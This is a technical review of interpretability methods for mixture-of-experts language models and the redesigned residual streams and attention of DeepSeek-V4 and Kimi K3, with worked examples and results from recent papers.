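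A shift like this is hard to detect from one token but can be clear over a long text. Suppose a group of experts receives 40% of the tokens in mathematics and 20% in other text. Seeing one token go to this group only doubles the odds that the text is mathematics. Over 1,000 tokens, the expected counts are 400 and 200, and random variation would be only about 15 either way if tokens were independent. DeepSeek's maps can therefore show subjects clearly even though individual routing choices are hard to interpret.

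The format of a text causes a similar shift. Within the same subject, multiple-choice questions and free-form text shared only about 35% of their selected neurons, compared with more than 60% for two samples in the same format. Someone comparing law exams with mathematics essays could therefore mistake a difference in format for a difference in subject.

Nandakumar, Xiang and colleagues (2026) prove in *A theoretical model for task routing in mixture-of-expert transformers* that a one-layer MoE model can send each type of fact to its own expert. For example, sentences like "Paris is in France" can go to one expert and sentences like "Hindi is spoken widely in India" to another. In their experiments on artificial data, tasks and experts matched much more clearly when training directly rewarded this matching than under standard training.

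### Layers that ignore context

Context can affect routing more in deeper layers. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick found that gpt-oss-20b's first layer used mostly the same experts for "apple" in everyday text and in text about programming, but later layers used increasingly different ones.

In the three hash-routed layers of DeepSeek-V4, context cannot affect which experts are chosen. Both versions have these layers, so routing is learned in 40 of 43 layers in V4-Flash and 58 of 61 in V4-Pro. According to the Transformers library's guide to *DeepSeek-V4*, the model still calculates a weight for each of the six chosen experts in the hash-routed layers. These weights can therefore vary with context, but a log that records only which experts ran will not include them.

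The hash layers could still be useful as a control. Routing there will differ between texts on two subjects only because the texts contain different words. If routing differs more in a later layer, the extra difference suggests that the learned router is responding to something beyond vocabulary.

### What a routing log is good for

Routing logs contain more information than people can read in them. Nuriyev and Kulp (2026), in *Expert Selections In MoE Models Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text*, trained a network to reconstruct text from expert choices alone, and it recovered 91.2% of the tokens in 32-token passages. Anyone who stores routing logs should protect them as carefully as the text. The result is less helpful for interpretability, because a researcher normally has the text already and wants to know what the model did with it.

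Routing logs are better suited to comparing large samples. A developer could check whether a new set of requests is routed to the experts in the same proportions as last month's, or whether a model's routing changes partway through a long reasoning trace. Such comparisons should hold format and writing style constant, analyze each layer separately, and include the text the model generates.

Routing patterns might also help detect unusual inputs. Wang, Hayou and Nalisnick measured a router's confidence as the highest share that any expert receives after a softmax. Confidence fell when they shuffled or reversed the tokens of 16 web texts. A monitor could watch for such drops, but it would need the router's scores, which vLLM's routing record omits. Scrambled text is also an easy case, and the test does not show whether confidence would fall for a cleverly worded harmful request, or how often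 it would fall for harmless text in a rare language.

Identical routing does not establish that a model is doing the same thing in two cases. Experts receive the whole activation, including the directions that the router ignores, so the same experts can compute very different results for two tokens. A difference in routing also does not show that the chosen experts caused a difference in behaviour. Testing that requires an intervention. For example, *What Gets Activated* (Hu, Li and colleagues, 2026) raised and lowered the routing weights of experts associated with a subject. In the contract example, unfamiliar routing would be a reason to look more closely, but the model could be doing more than summarising even if its routing looked familiar.

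## How can a computation be traced when every token takes its own path?

Researchers developed attribution graphs on dense models. These graphs trace one predicted token back to the prompt. In an MoE model, a graph can describe only the experts that ran, and a small change in an activation can switch the token to different experts.

### Building a graph for a dense model

In *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024), Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda worked out how to connect transcoder features in different layers. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, extended this into the method that most later work follows:

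1. Train transcoders to imitate the feed-forward layers. A per-layer transcoder contributes only to its own layer's output. A cross-layer transcoder also contributes to later layers, so the graph doesn't repeat the same feature at every layer.
2. Run the model on one prompt with the transcoders in place of the feed-forward layers. Because they are never exact, add an error term at each layer to make up the difference. The output on this prompt then matches the original exactly.
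3. Freeze the attention patterns (how much each token draws from each earlier one) and the normalisation factors (the numbers that rescale each activation) at their values from this run. Everything between one feature and the next is now linear.
4. Calculate how much each active feature contributes to each later feature and to the predicted token.
5. Prune the graph to the nodes and links with the most influence on the prediction.

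The contribution of feature s to feature t is

A = aₛ · dₛᵀ J rₜ

Here aₛ is the activation of s, dₛ is the direction that s adds to the residual stream, and rₜ is the direction that activates t. The matrix J describes how the frozen attention and the residual stream carry a vector from s to t. The contributions to a feature add up to its input. For example, if feature A has an activation of 2 and a weight of 0.6 towards feature B, it contributes 1.2. If the token's initial vector adds 0.5 and an error term adds 0.3, B's input is 2.0. If B's threshold were 1, removing A would switch B off by lowering its input to 0.8.

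Ameisen and colleagues' pruning typically cuts the number of nodes tenfold, while the share of behaviour explained falls by 20%. Without the error terms, the largest transcoder for their 18-layer test model gave the same most likely token as the original on only half of the test prompts. Matching the output also doesn't prove that the replacement uses the same mechanism, so the researchers changed features in the original model and found that the effects mostly agreed with the graph. Because the method freezes attention, the graph shows what information moved between tokens, but not why the model attended to those tokens.

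Training the transcoders takes most of the compute. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) trained a cross-layer transcoder for the dense Llama 3.2 1B in 17 hours on eight H100 GPUs, using about 4 TB of compressed activations. Once the transcoders exist, generating a graph takes from a few seconds for a 0.6-billion-parameter model to a minute or two for a 14-billion-parameter one, according to *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026).

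### The jump at a selection boundary

This method doesn't cover how an MoE layer chooses its experts. *Geometric and Stochastic Analysis of Discontinuities in Sparse Mixture-of-Experts* (Tran Huu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) divides the space of possible activations into one region for each set of selected experts. The layer's output changes smoothly inside a region and can jump at its edge, where a selected and an unselected expert have equal scores. The paper proves that ties between just two experts account for nearly all the space close to an edge. A researcher can therefore concentrate on the margin, the gap between the lowest score among the selected experts and the highest among the rest. The proofs don't show how often real tokens have a small margin, because real activations don't fill the space evenly.

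Suppose a layer selects two experts per token, and experts 1, 2 and 3 have the highest scores, at 0.80, 0.51 and 0.49. The router picks experts 1 and 2, with expert 2 ahead of expert 3 by 0.02. It divides the two selected scores by their sum, 1.31, to get weights of 0.611 and 0.389. Suppose also that expert 1's output would add 1 to a later feature's input, expert 2's would add 2, and expert 3's would subtract 1. The layer then contributes 0.611 × 1 + 0.389 × 2 = 1.389 to that input.

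A researcher now suppresses a feature in an earlier layer, which lowers expert 2's score by 0.015 and raises expert 3's by the same amount. For simplicity, we assume the experts' outputs stay the same. Expert 3 then scores 0.01 higher than expert 2 and takes second place. The layer contributes 0.613 × 1 + 0.387 × (−1) = 0.226, which is 1.163 less than before.

The gradient predicts a fall of 0.007. This accounts for the slightly lower weight of expert 2, but expert 3 had no effect on the original output, so the gradient with respect to its score is zero. *Router Drift Control* (2026) explains that standard training code also treats the selected experts as fixed when it computes gradients, so the derivatives are valid only away from a boundary. An attribution graph of the original run has the same limitation because it contains no nodes for expert 3.

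An intervention can't change which experts are selected if it moves every expert's routing value by less than half the margin. *ReMoE* (2026) proves this for routing probabilities, and *Coarse-Graining Recursive Expert Computation* (2026) proves it for raw scores. In the example, half the margin is 0.01, and the intervention exceeded it. For DeepSeek-V3, the researcher has to measure the margin after adding the load-balancing biases.

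When steering a model, a researcher can calculate the strength at which two experts will swap. Adding a vector v with strength α directly to the router's input raises expert j's raw score relative to expert i's by α(eⱼ − eᵢ)·v, where eᵢ and eⱼ are the router's vectors for the two experts. If expert i leads by 0.02 and (eⱼ − eᵢ)·v is 0.5, the experts swap at a strength of 0.04. This calculation covers only the first affected layer. *When Can Depth Replace Precision?* (2026) points out that a swapped expert changes the residual stream, which changes the router scores in later layers.

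### Frozen and free routes

After changing a feature, the researcher can let the routers choose again or force the model to use the original experts. The researcher can also leave the feature unchanged and force the model to use the experts chosen in the run where it was changed. The table shows all three interventions on the example, with the experts' weights recalculated each time.

| Feature | Experts | Change in the example | Question it answers |
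|---|---|---|---|
| Suppressed | Original (routes frozen) | −0.007 | How does the feature act through the experts that ran? |
| Suppressed | Chosen again (routes free) | −1.163 | What would the model do without the feature? |
| Unchanged | From the changed run | −1.149 | What does the swap of experts do by itself? |

A graph built from gradients describes the effects of features when each token's route through the experts is held fixed. Researchers usually test it by changing a feature in the original model, where the router can respond by selecting different experts. The test can therefore fail because the selection changed, even if the graph describes the original experts correctly. Running the test with routes fixed and again with routes free shows whether this happened. If the graph matches the fixed result but not the free one, the explanation is missing the router's choice. Lasy and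 colleagues' estimates of which features push an expert over its selection threshold could supply that part.

Frozen routes also have a drawback. They make experts process activations that the router would have sent elsewhere, so the result describes a situation that never occurs in normal use. Researchers should also report whether they froze only the choice of experts or their routing weights too. In the example, freezing the weights would reduce the effect from −0.007 to zero.

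Gu (2026), in *Detecting a Route Flip Is Easier Than Knowing Whether to Fix It*, used this kind of design to study damage from rounding. Gu simulated storing OLMoE's KV cache at four bits per number, which made the model's predictions worse, and then imposed the routes and routing weights from the undamaged run. This removed about 31% of the damage, and 23% in a planned repeat. In the repeat, the changed routes added 0.0175 to the damaged model's prediction error, but only 0.0092 when Gu imposed them on the undamaged model. Routing's share of the damage therefore had no single value, because the effect of the routes depended on the state of the rest of the model.

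Large effects on individual tokens can also cancel out in the averages. In DeepSeek-MoE-16B, harmful route changes added 0.204 to the average error and helpful ones removed 0.182, cancelling about 90% of the harm. This cancellation doesn't happen in a graph for a single token. Gu found that a small margin predicted route changes in OLMoE fairly well (AUC 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect) but did not predict whether a change would be harmful (AUC 0.49). These are pilot results from one independent researcher, and rounding a cache differs from suppressing a feature, so the percentages may not apply to interpretability experiments.

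### One transcoder per layer or one per expert

A transcoder can imitate a whole MoE layer, including the router and experts. Existing graph software can then handle the layer as if it were dense. However, the transcoder has to learn, from examples, where the layer's output jumps, and its features don't show which expert did the computation.

A transcoder for an MoE layer may also need to be very large. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features in dense models are close copies of single neurons. They advise against using transcoders with fewer than four times as many features as the layer has neurons, which they say rules out transcoders for MoE models in practice. Each MoE layer in DeepSeek-V3 has 257 experts, including the shared one, with 2,048 neurons each. That makes 526,336 neurons, so a transcoder would need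 2.1 million features. Each feature has two vectors of 7,168 entries, so the transcoder would have 30 billion parameters for one layer and 1.75 trillion for all 58 MoE layers, 2.6 times as many as V3 itself.

Shabalin and Piotrowski trained whole-layer transcoders for a single layer of Qwen3.5-35B-A3B that contains 131,584 neurons. In the standard version, 15.8% of the features closely matched a single neuron, and 25.6% of the neurons had a match. Starting the training from the neurons' own directions raised these figures to 30.7% and 44.0%. They had expected a perfectly trained transcoder of the usual size to do little more than copy every neuron, but both versions they trained copied less than half of them. The PyPI page for the graph-building software *circuit-tracer* also lists a cross-layer transcoder for gpt-oss-20b among those the software supports, but gives no results for it.

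The alternative is a separate transcoder for each expert. V3 would need 14,848 (58 × 256) for its routed experts, each of which receives about 3% of tokens on average. *The Router Already Knows* (Bistras and Johnson, 2026) tried this design on one layer of Google's Gemma 4 26B-A4B, which has 128 routed experts and selects eight for each token. Each transcoder had 512 features, of which up to four could be active at once. When the router selected an expert, that expert's transcoder predicted its output from the layer's input.

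They compared this with other ways of assigning the dictionaries, training on 10 million tokens of web text. The last column shows what share of the variation in the experts' outputs each version predicted.

| How the router's choice selected a dictionary | Dictionaries × features | Share predicted |
|---|---|---|
| By expert | 128 × 512 | 43.2% |
| By the expert's rank among the eight | 8 × 512 | 37.1% |
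| By rank, with larger dictionaries | 8 × 8,192 | 34.7% |
| By expert, reshuffled for every text | 128 × 512 | 11.8% |

Knowing which expert ran was clearly helpful. The reshuffled version is a weak comparison because its dictionaries had no information about which of the eight experts to imitate. Geometry may partly explain the lead over the other two. Each expert in this model has 704 neurons, so its outputs can vary in at most 704 of the 2,816 dimensions, and a dictionary tied to one expert needs to cover only those. Bistras and Johnson did not measure how much of the lead this explains.

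The experiment did not compare this design with a whole-layer transcoder, so it can't settle which is better. The transcoders left over half of the variation unpredicted. The experiment also did not test whether people can understand the features, or whether the model still works when the transcoders replace the experts.

For V3, the amount of text should be manageable. Each Gemma expert received about 625,000 of the 10 million tokens on average. V3's experts would average as many from 20 million tokens, although uneven routing would leave some with far fewer. Under the four-to-one advice, each V3 expert would need 8,192 features. The total storage would be about the same as for whole-layer transcoders, but each token would search 65,536 features across eight dictionaries instead of 2.1 million. But in Bistras and Johnson's test, a design with a similar reduction took 10% to 16% longer to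 train than the version with larger dictionaries.

Per-expert transcoders are also well suited to comparing frozen and free routes, because they keep the original router. When an intervention causes the router to select a new expert, that expert's features are included. A whole-layer transcoder would need to have already learned the effect of the switch.

### Graphs built from an MoE model's own neurons

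Researchers can avoid training transcoders by using neurons as the nodes, as Arora and colleagues did for dense models. Shabalin and Piotrowski found one reason to expect this to work better in MoE models. They looked for neurons that respond to particular two-word phrases and found them for 20.1% of phrases in Gemma 4 26B-A4B, but for almost none in a dense model.

The October 2026 paper includes an appendix with a preliminary study of graphs from MoE models. The researchers manually inspected a few graphs from Qwen3-Coder-Next-Base, which selects 10 of 512 experts, and Qwen3.5-A3B-Base, which selects 8 of 256. In many layers, one routed expert dominated the graph, and its neurons had similar themes. The shared expert was also important, although most of its neurons were polysemantic. The researchers suggest that individual experts may be polysemantic too, with a few neurons of one expert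 combining to represent a feature. That would fit Lasy and colleagues' view of experts as bundles, but the study covered too few graphs to establish it.

The figures in the appendix come from running Gemma 4 26B-A4B on 23 short prompts covering code, facts, arithmetic, sequences and languages other than English. For each layer, Shabalin and Piotrowski added up the influence of each expert's neurons on the prediction. In the routed part of a layer, the top two experts accounted for more than half of the influence. The Gini index is 0 when all experts have equal influence and approaches 1 when one expert has all of it. It averaged 0.92, compared with 0.62 when Shabalin and Piotrowski divided each neuron's influence evenly among the eight experts active on its token.

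This concentration is partly due to how few neurons remain in a graph. Shabalin and Piotrowski repeated the calculation using only layers with at least 20 routed neurons in every graph, and the values fell to 0.88 and 0.55. But even 20 equally influential neurons in 20 different experts would give a Gini index of 1 − 20/128 = 0.84. The top two experts' share is better evidence that a few experts dominate.

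If the pattern holds in larger models, tracing would be much easier, since a researcher might need to examine only one or two experts per layer instead of eight. However, the routed experts often had less influence than the shared expert, and in layers 25 to 29 pruning removed all of their neurons. Shabalin and Piotrowski leave open whether routed experts matter less there or whether the method underestimates them. Removing the routed experts in those layers and measuring the change in the output would help distinguish the two explanations.

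### The same text can take different routes

All of these methods depend on knowing which experts ran. When two experts are nearly tied, rounding differences can change which experts run, even between two runs of the same model on the same text. Computers round after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of additions, which can change with the software, the hardware and the number of texts in a batch. In bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, 256 + 1 rounds back to 256, and adding another 1 leaves it there. Adding the two ones first gives 258. GPU programs usually add with more precision, which shrinks the differences but doesn't remove them.

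The best measurements of how routing differs between programs come from reinforcement learning, where developers usually generate answers with a fast serving engine and then compute gradients with separate training software. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers*, generated answers to 2,048 mathematics problems with Qwen3-30B-A3B in the serving engine SGLang, then passed the same text through the training program Megatron. About 10% of the routing decisions differed, and 94% of tokens had a different expert in at least one layer. If the differences were independent across the model's 48 layers, more than 99% of tokens would have had one, so some tokens must be more prone to them than others.

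These differences affected the predictions. Ma and colleagues measured the gap between the two programs' probabilities with KL divergence, which is zero when they agree exactly. It was 0.00154 for the MoE model and 0.00064 for a dense model, Qwen3-8B. Their remedy, rollout routing replay, records the experts chosen during generation and forces the training software to use them. It reduced the gap to 0.00075, removing nearly 90% of the MoE model's excess over the dense one. On the same MoE model, *Relax* (2026) reports a smaller reduction of about 38%, using a different measure. The *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) calls replay the most important MoE-specific change for keeping reinforcement learning stable.

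Interpretability researchers face the same problem when they generate text in a serving engine and analyse it in ordinary PyTorch code. The 10% figure may not hold for other set-ups, because Ma and colleagues tested one model and one pair of programs and did not measure the effects of precision, batch size and software separately. It is still large enough that a researcher shouldn't assume a second run reproduces the first. Feeding a finished reasoning trace back into the model, as Goodfire did with Kimi K2 Thinking, carries this risk even within one engine, because the model processes the tokens in different batches.

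Replay would reduce the problem here too. Like vLLM, SGLang can return which experts were chosen, according to *Miles v0.1* (2026). The researcher can record these choices during generation and force the same ones in the run that produces the graph. The match still won't be exact, because replay fixes only the choice of experts. *Stale but Stable* (2026) notes that activations and router scores can still differ. If the text came from a hosted service that returns no routing record, the researcher can't recover the original route, and can only repeat the analysis with different batch sizes and software and keep the links that appear in every graph.

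## What happens to existing methods when attention and the residual stream are redesigned?

Attribution graphs, probes, lenses and steering all rely on a single residual stream, and attribution graphs also need attention weights that link one token to another. DeepSeek-V4 and Kimi K3 change both the residual stream and attention, so researchers have to decide what each method should measure before they can use it on these models.

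### Four residual streams

Where an ordinary transformer turns a token's vector x into x + F(x) at each sublayer (attention or feed-forward network), V4 keeps four such vectors per token and updates them through manifold-constrained hyper-connections (mHC). *DeepSeek-V4* gives the rule as

X′ = B X + C F(A X)

The four rows of X are the streams. The model calculates the other three sets of weights separately for each token at every sublayer:

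- A holds four read weights between 0 and 1. They blend the streams into one vector of ordinary width, which is the sublayer's input.
- C holds four write weights between 0 and 2, which set how much of the sublayer's output each stream receives.
- B is a four-by-four matrix that mixes the existing streams. It has no negative entries, and each row and column adds up to 1, which keeps the streams from growing out of control over many layers.

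For example, suppose there are two streams, (1, 0) and (0, 2), with read weights of 0.8 and 0.1. The sublayer's input is 0.8 × (1, 0) + 0.1 × (0, 2) = (0.8, 0.2). If the sublayer returns (1, 1), the write weights are 0.2 and 1.5, and each stream is replaced by a mix of 90% itself and 10% the other before the output is added, the new streams are (0.9, 0.2) + (0.2, 0.2) = (1.1, 0.4) and (0.1, 1.8) + (1.5, 1.5) = (1.6, 3.3).

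In an ordinary model, every later sublayer receives all of that output, apart from normalisation. In this model, a next sublayer with read weights of 0.8 and 0.1 receives 0.8 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.31 times the output. With read weights of 0.1 and 0.8, it receives 1.22 times the output. For sublayers further apart, the multiplier also depends on the mixing matrices between them, but it is still a single number because the matrices mix whole streams, not the entries within them. An attribution graph can therefore handle the four streams by multiplying each direct link by this number.

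### How V4-Flash uses its streams

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *How Does mHC Use Its Residual Streams?*, measured these weights in V4-Flash, which has 43 layers and 86 sublayers, on 512 web texts of 1,024 tokens. If p₁ to p₄ are the four streams' shares of the read weight, the effective number of streams is 1 / (p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + p₄²). This is 4 when the shares are equal and 1.72 when they are 0.7, 0.3, 0 and 0. The average was 2.0 for reading and 1.8 for writing.

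No stream dominated the whole network. Stream 0 or 1 had the largest read weight at 32 of the 44 sublayers in layers 0 to 21, and stream 2 or 3 did at 36 of the 42 sublayers in later layers. At 38% of sublayers, the model read most from one stream and wrote most to another. The streams also held different content. After the first layer, their average cosine similarity was 0.40, where 1 means the same direction.

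Zhao and colleagues measured little mixing between streams. At a typical sublayer in layers 0 to 21, each stream took about 9% of its carried-over content from the other three, and after that about 2%. Even 2% per sublayer could replace about half of a stream's content over 42 sublayers, so the size of the weights doesn't show whether mixing matters. The researchers tested whether it does by changing the weights in the trained model. An increase in perplexity means the model got worse at predicting real text.

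| Change to V4-Flash | Perplexity | Average score on six tests (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Keep the three largest read weights | +2.4% | −0.38 |
| Keep the three largest write weights | +2.7% | −0.05 |
| Keep the two largest read weights | +12.1% | −2.92 |
| Keep the two largest write weights | +14.0% | −6.59 |
| No mixing in layers 22–42 | +1.9% | +0.04 |
| No mixing in layers 0–21 | +41.4% | not reported |
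| Fixed average mixing in layers 0–21 | +0.2% | −0.25 |

Early mixing matters but hardly needs to vary between tokens, so researchers can probably hold the mixing matrices constant when tracing a computation. Zhao and colleagues did not run the same test on the read and write weights, which may depend more on the token.

Average results can also hide a large drop on one kind of task. With only the two largest write weights, V4-Flash kept its score of 85.4% on the general-knowledge test MMLU, but its score on the school mathematics test GSM8K fell from 95.8% to 58.2%. A simplified description of the streams could therefore work for recalling facts but fail for multi-step calculations.

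### What "the activation at layer 20" means

A researcher who wants to train a probe or an SAE on V4-Flash has several vectors to choose from:

| Choice | Numbers per token | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| All four streams side by side | 16,384 | Four times the storage, and a larger probe or SAE |
| Average of the four streams | 4,096 | Loses the differences between streams |
| One stream | 4,096 | Later sublayers may hardly read it |
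| Input to one sublayer | 4,096 | Leaves out what other sublayers will read |

The average behaves most like an ordinary residual stream. Because the columns of B add up to 1, mixing doesn't change the sum of the streams. In the example, the sum goes from (1, 2) to (2.7, 3.7) entirely because of the sublayer's output. But swapping the two original streams would change the sublayer's input from (0.8, 0.2) to (0.1, 1.6), and a probe on the average couldn't detect the swap because the average would stay the same.

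Recording all four streams is the safest choice, but it takes a lot of storage. V4-Pro needs 57 KB per token at one layer, or 172 TB for 3 billion tokens, compared with 43 TB for DeepSeek-V3. Tools such as interp-engine can already access models with several streams, but researchers still need to report which vector they used.

Steering requires a similar choice. If a researcher adds a vector v to every stream, mixing leaves the addition intact because each row of B also sums to 1. The next sublayer's input then shifts by v times the sum of that sublayer's read weights, which is 0.9v in the example. Adding v to only one stream shifts the input by 0.8v or 0.1v, depending on the stream. Since read weights vary between sublayers and tokens, the same steering strength can have very different effects at two layers.

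Evidence from small models is mixed on whether studying one stream is enough. *Analyzing Stream Collapse in Hyper-Connections* reports that both signal and interpretable features concentrate in one dominant stream in models with 120 and 360 million parameters, but V4-Flash shows no such pattern. In *Ablate and Rescue*, Peng, Rai and colleagues (2026) trained a 781-million-parameter mHC model, set two streams to zero and then restored one of them. With streams 1 and 3 removed, restoring stream 3 undid 82% of the damage on average, while restoring stream 1 undid 67%, although the two had similar content. The model was weak, completing only 65 of 21,919 factual prompts correctly, but the result suggests that similar streams may not be interchangeable.

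Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has four residual streams and learns how to read from and write to them, but has no matrix to mix them, according to Raschka's *Gated Residuals*. Kimi K3 replaces the running sum with attention residuals. It groups its 93 layers into eight blocks and keeps a summary vector for each finished block, according to *Low-Rank Attention Residuals* (2026). Each sublayer takes a weighted combination of up to nine vectors: the token's initial vector, these summaries and the current block's partial sum. If the blocks are about equal in size, layer 20 is in the second block and combines three vectors. A hook that copies only the partial sum would miss the other two.

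### Attention over pooled tokens

In ordinary attention, each earlier token has a key and a value. The model compares the current token's query with each key, and the current token takes in the corresponding value if the query and key match. Each layer has many attention heads that do this in parallel, and an attention map shows how much weight a head gives to each earlier token.

DeepSeek-V3 already departs from this slightly by using latent attention, which *End-to-End Context Compression at Scale* (2026) traces to DeepSeek-V2. The model stores one short vector per token and reconstructs every head's keys and values from it. pillumina (2026), in *DeepSeek-V4-Flash 架构深度拆解*, gives the vector's length as 512. Attention maps still work because each token has its own entry, but editing a stored vector changes the keys and values of all heads.

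V4 pools several tokens into each entry. It has two kinds of compressed attention, in alternating layers:

- Compressed sparse attention makes one entry for every four tokens. Each entry is a weighted blend of eight tokens, because it also draws on the previous four. A small scoring network called the indexer then selects 512 entries for the current token in V4-Flash, or 1,024 in V4-Pro, and attention ignores the rest.
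- Heavily compressed attention makes one entry for every 128 tokens and uses all the entries.

Both also read the latest 128 tokens uncompressed. According to *Language Models Can Control Their Own Attention* (2026), V4-Flash has 21 layers of the sparse kind and 20 of the heavily compressed kind, and its first two layers read only recent tokens. The table shows what one head's attention map would contain for a million-token text, at two bytes per weight.

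| | Ordinary attention | Sparse, 4 tokens per entry | 128 tokens per entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entries for the whole text | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 7,812 |
| Weights for the last token | 1,000,000 | 640 | 7,940 |
| Smallest unit of distant text | 1 token | about 4 tokens | 128 tokens |
| Storage for the full map | 1 TB | 1.3 GB | 8 GB |

V4's maps are small enough to store, but much less precise. In the heavily compressed layers, a weight on distant text points to a passage of roughly 100 English words. In the sparse layers, the indexer discards 99.8% of the entries before attention begins. The map leaves out the indexer's scores, so it can't show whether an entry narrowly missed selection. As with expert routing, a small change in an activation can replace one selected entry with another.

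An attention weight on an entry also can't be split into a single share for each token, because V4 uses different pooling weights for each of the entry's 512 channels. If an entry pools tokens P and Q, P might supply 90% of one channel and only 20% of another. A researcher can still calculate how much P contributes along a chosen direction, such as the direction that activates a feature, but must freeze the pooling weights and the normalisation that follows, as well as the attention weights.

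Blocking a token also has to work differently. Researchers often test whether a head needs an earlier token by setting the head's attention weight on that token to zero. In V4, that would block a whole entry of pooled tokens, so they would have to remove the token before pooling and recompute every entry that includes it. *Adapting Tree-Structured Speculative Decoding to DeepSeek-V4 for Efficient Inference* (2026) describes the same difficulty in speeding up generation, where software can't treat V4's stored context as a list of independent tokens.

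V4 also adds a learned constant to the denominator when it calculates attention weights. A head's weights can therefore add up to much less than 1, and a weight that makes up a large share of a tiny total may have little effect.

### Layers that keep a running state

Recent Qwen and Kimi models replace most of their attention layers with linear attention, which stores no entries for individual tokens. Each head keeps one matrix S and updates it at every token:

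S′ = (I − β k kᵀ) D S + β k vᵀ

Here k is the token's key, v is its value, β sets how strongly the head writes, and D shrinks the old contents. The first term partly erases whatever the head had stored under k, and the second writes v there. Gated DeltaNet, the version in recent Qwen models, shrinks the whole state by one factor per token (Siems, Grazzi and colleagues, 2026, *Complex KDA*). Kimi Delta Attention has a separate factor for each channel.

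Suppose the state is a single number, there is no shrinking, and every key is 1. The first token writes 3 with β = 1, so the state is 3. The second writes 5 with β = 0.5, so the state becomes 0.5 × 3 + 0.5 × 5 = 4. Someone who sees only the 4 cannot tell which tokens produced it.

However, a researcher who has the keys, values and factors for every token can work backwards to find that each token contributed with a weight of 0.5. The same calculation works for full-size heads and gives an implied attention map. Each weight in the map describes how much of a token's value is left in what the head reads out. The weights can be negative and needn't add up to 1, so researchers can't read them as shares of attention.

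Kimi K3 still uses full attention in every fourth layer and in the last one, according to SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 inference benchmarks*. Only these 24 of its 93 layers have ordinary attention maps. In the other 69, each head's state is a 128-by-128 matrix, according to codepointer's *How Kimi K3 Engineered Its Way to the Frontier*. The matrix holds 16,384 numbers regardless of the text's length.

### K3's experts work in a smaller space

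K3 also changes the MoE layer. In Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GC-MoE K3*, the routed part is

y = U · norm( Σ gᵢ Eᵢ(Wx) )

The matrix W reduces the token's vector x from 7,168 numbers to 3,584 before it enters the routed experts. The layer adds the outputs of the 16 selected experts, normalises the sum, and returns it to full width with a second shared matrix, U. The router and the two shared experts use the full vector as input.

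The router can therefore select an expert based on information that the expert never receives. Similarly, a steering vector that W maps to zero can change which routed experts run without changing their input.

Normalising the sum makes each expert's contribution depend on the others. Suppose two experts supply (3, 0) and (0, 4) after weighting. Their sum is (3, 4), and dividing by its root mean square, 3.54, gives (0.85, 1.13). Without the second expert, the sum is (3, 0), which normalises to (1.41, 0), so removing one expert makes the other's contribution 67% larger. Attribution graphs avoid this by freezing the normalisation factor, but anyone who tests an expert by removing it has to separate the loss of its own contribution from the rescaling of the others. On the positive side, transcoders for individual experts would need vectors only half as long.

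### The Jacobian lens on DeepSeek-V4-Flash

The Jacobian lens is one of the few published methods with a version for V4. Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced it to find words that a model is inclined to produce now or later in the text. Whereas the logit lens skips the remaining layers, the Jacobian lens estimates what they usually do:

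1. For one prompt, calculate how a small change to the activation at layer ℓ would change the final residual stream at the same token and each later one. The table of these effects is called a Jacobian.
2. Average the Jacobians over tokens and prompts to get one matrix, J, for the layer.
3. Multiply a new activation h by J, then apply the model's usual final steps: softmax(W · norm(J h)), where W is the final matrix.

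On Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, the lens was better than the logit lens at finding unspoken intermediate concepts, such as "Mars" in a question about the colour of the fourth planet from the Sun. On multi-step questions, removing its directions changed the output about twice as much as removing those of the logit lens. It identifies only single-token concepts, and its results are noisy in roughly the first third of the layers. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a failed attempt to reproduce the method on a much smaller model.

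Other researchers fitted two versions of the lens to V4-Flash. The plain lens uses ordinary gradients, while the R-lens changes how gradients flow backwards without changing the model's output. *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers* describes a backward pass that treats normalisation factors as constants, simplifies the non-linear function inside each expert, and splits credit evenly where the expert multiplies two values. The V4-Flash version also freezes the router and holds the stream-mixing coefficients fixed. Zhao and colleagues' result with average mixing suggests that fixing the coefficients is reasonable.

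The developers tested whether each lens ranked the expected concept among its top ten words. The R-lens did better than the plain lens on all but the smallest models, and its lead was largest on V4-Flash. On 30 multi-step questions, removing the R-lens's direction for the intermediate concept also reduced accuracy more than removing the plain lens's. The post shows the V4-Flash scores only in charts.

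This lead may be overstated. The developers evaluated their own method and chose one of its settings, a fourfold weight on the shared expert's gradient, by comparing several values, while the plain lens had no such tuning. They also made all the changes for V4-Flash together, so the result doesn't show whether fixing the mixing coefficients helped.

The sample was also small. The model card, *DeepSeek-V4-Flash*, lists 25 prompts of up to 128 tokens, excluding the first four tokens of each. Gurnee and colleagues used 1,000 prompts by default, but found that 10 were enough to outperform the logit lens on Sonnet 4.5. An MoE model may need more, because 25 prompts supply at most 3,100 tokens, and each routed expert in V4-Flash would process only about 73 of them on average. Larger samples take a lot of compute. *Inkling J-space lens (n=250, all-layer)* gives figures for another large model that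 work out to about 290 H200 GPU-hours for 250 prompts.

*J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* and the model cards also don't specify whether the V4-Flash lens reads an average of the four streams, one stream or something else. The post lists the lens as 4,096 numbers wide, while the four streams together have 16,384. Anyone who wants to apply the lens to their own recordings has to find out from the code what it reads.

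### Which methods carry over

Methods that work inside a sublayer are the least affected, because V4's feed-forward layers still take in and return one vector per token.

| Method | Status | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Transcoders, neuron analysis and routing records in V4's MoE layers | Unchanged | Nothing beyond the usual difficulties of MoE models |
| Attention maps in K3's 24 full-attention layers | Unchanged | They cover only a quarter of the layers |
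| Probes, SAEs, lenses and steering on the residual stream | Needs redefinition | The researcher must choose which streams to use |
| Attribution graphs | Needs redefinition | Links need factors for reading, writing, mixing and pooling |
| Attention maps in linear layers | Needs redefinition | Implied weights replace attention weights |
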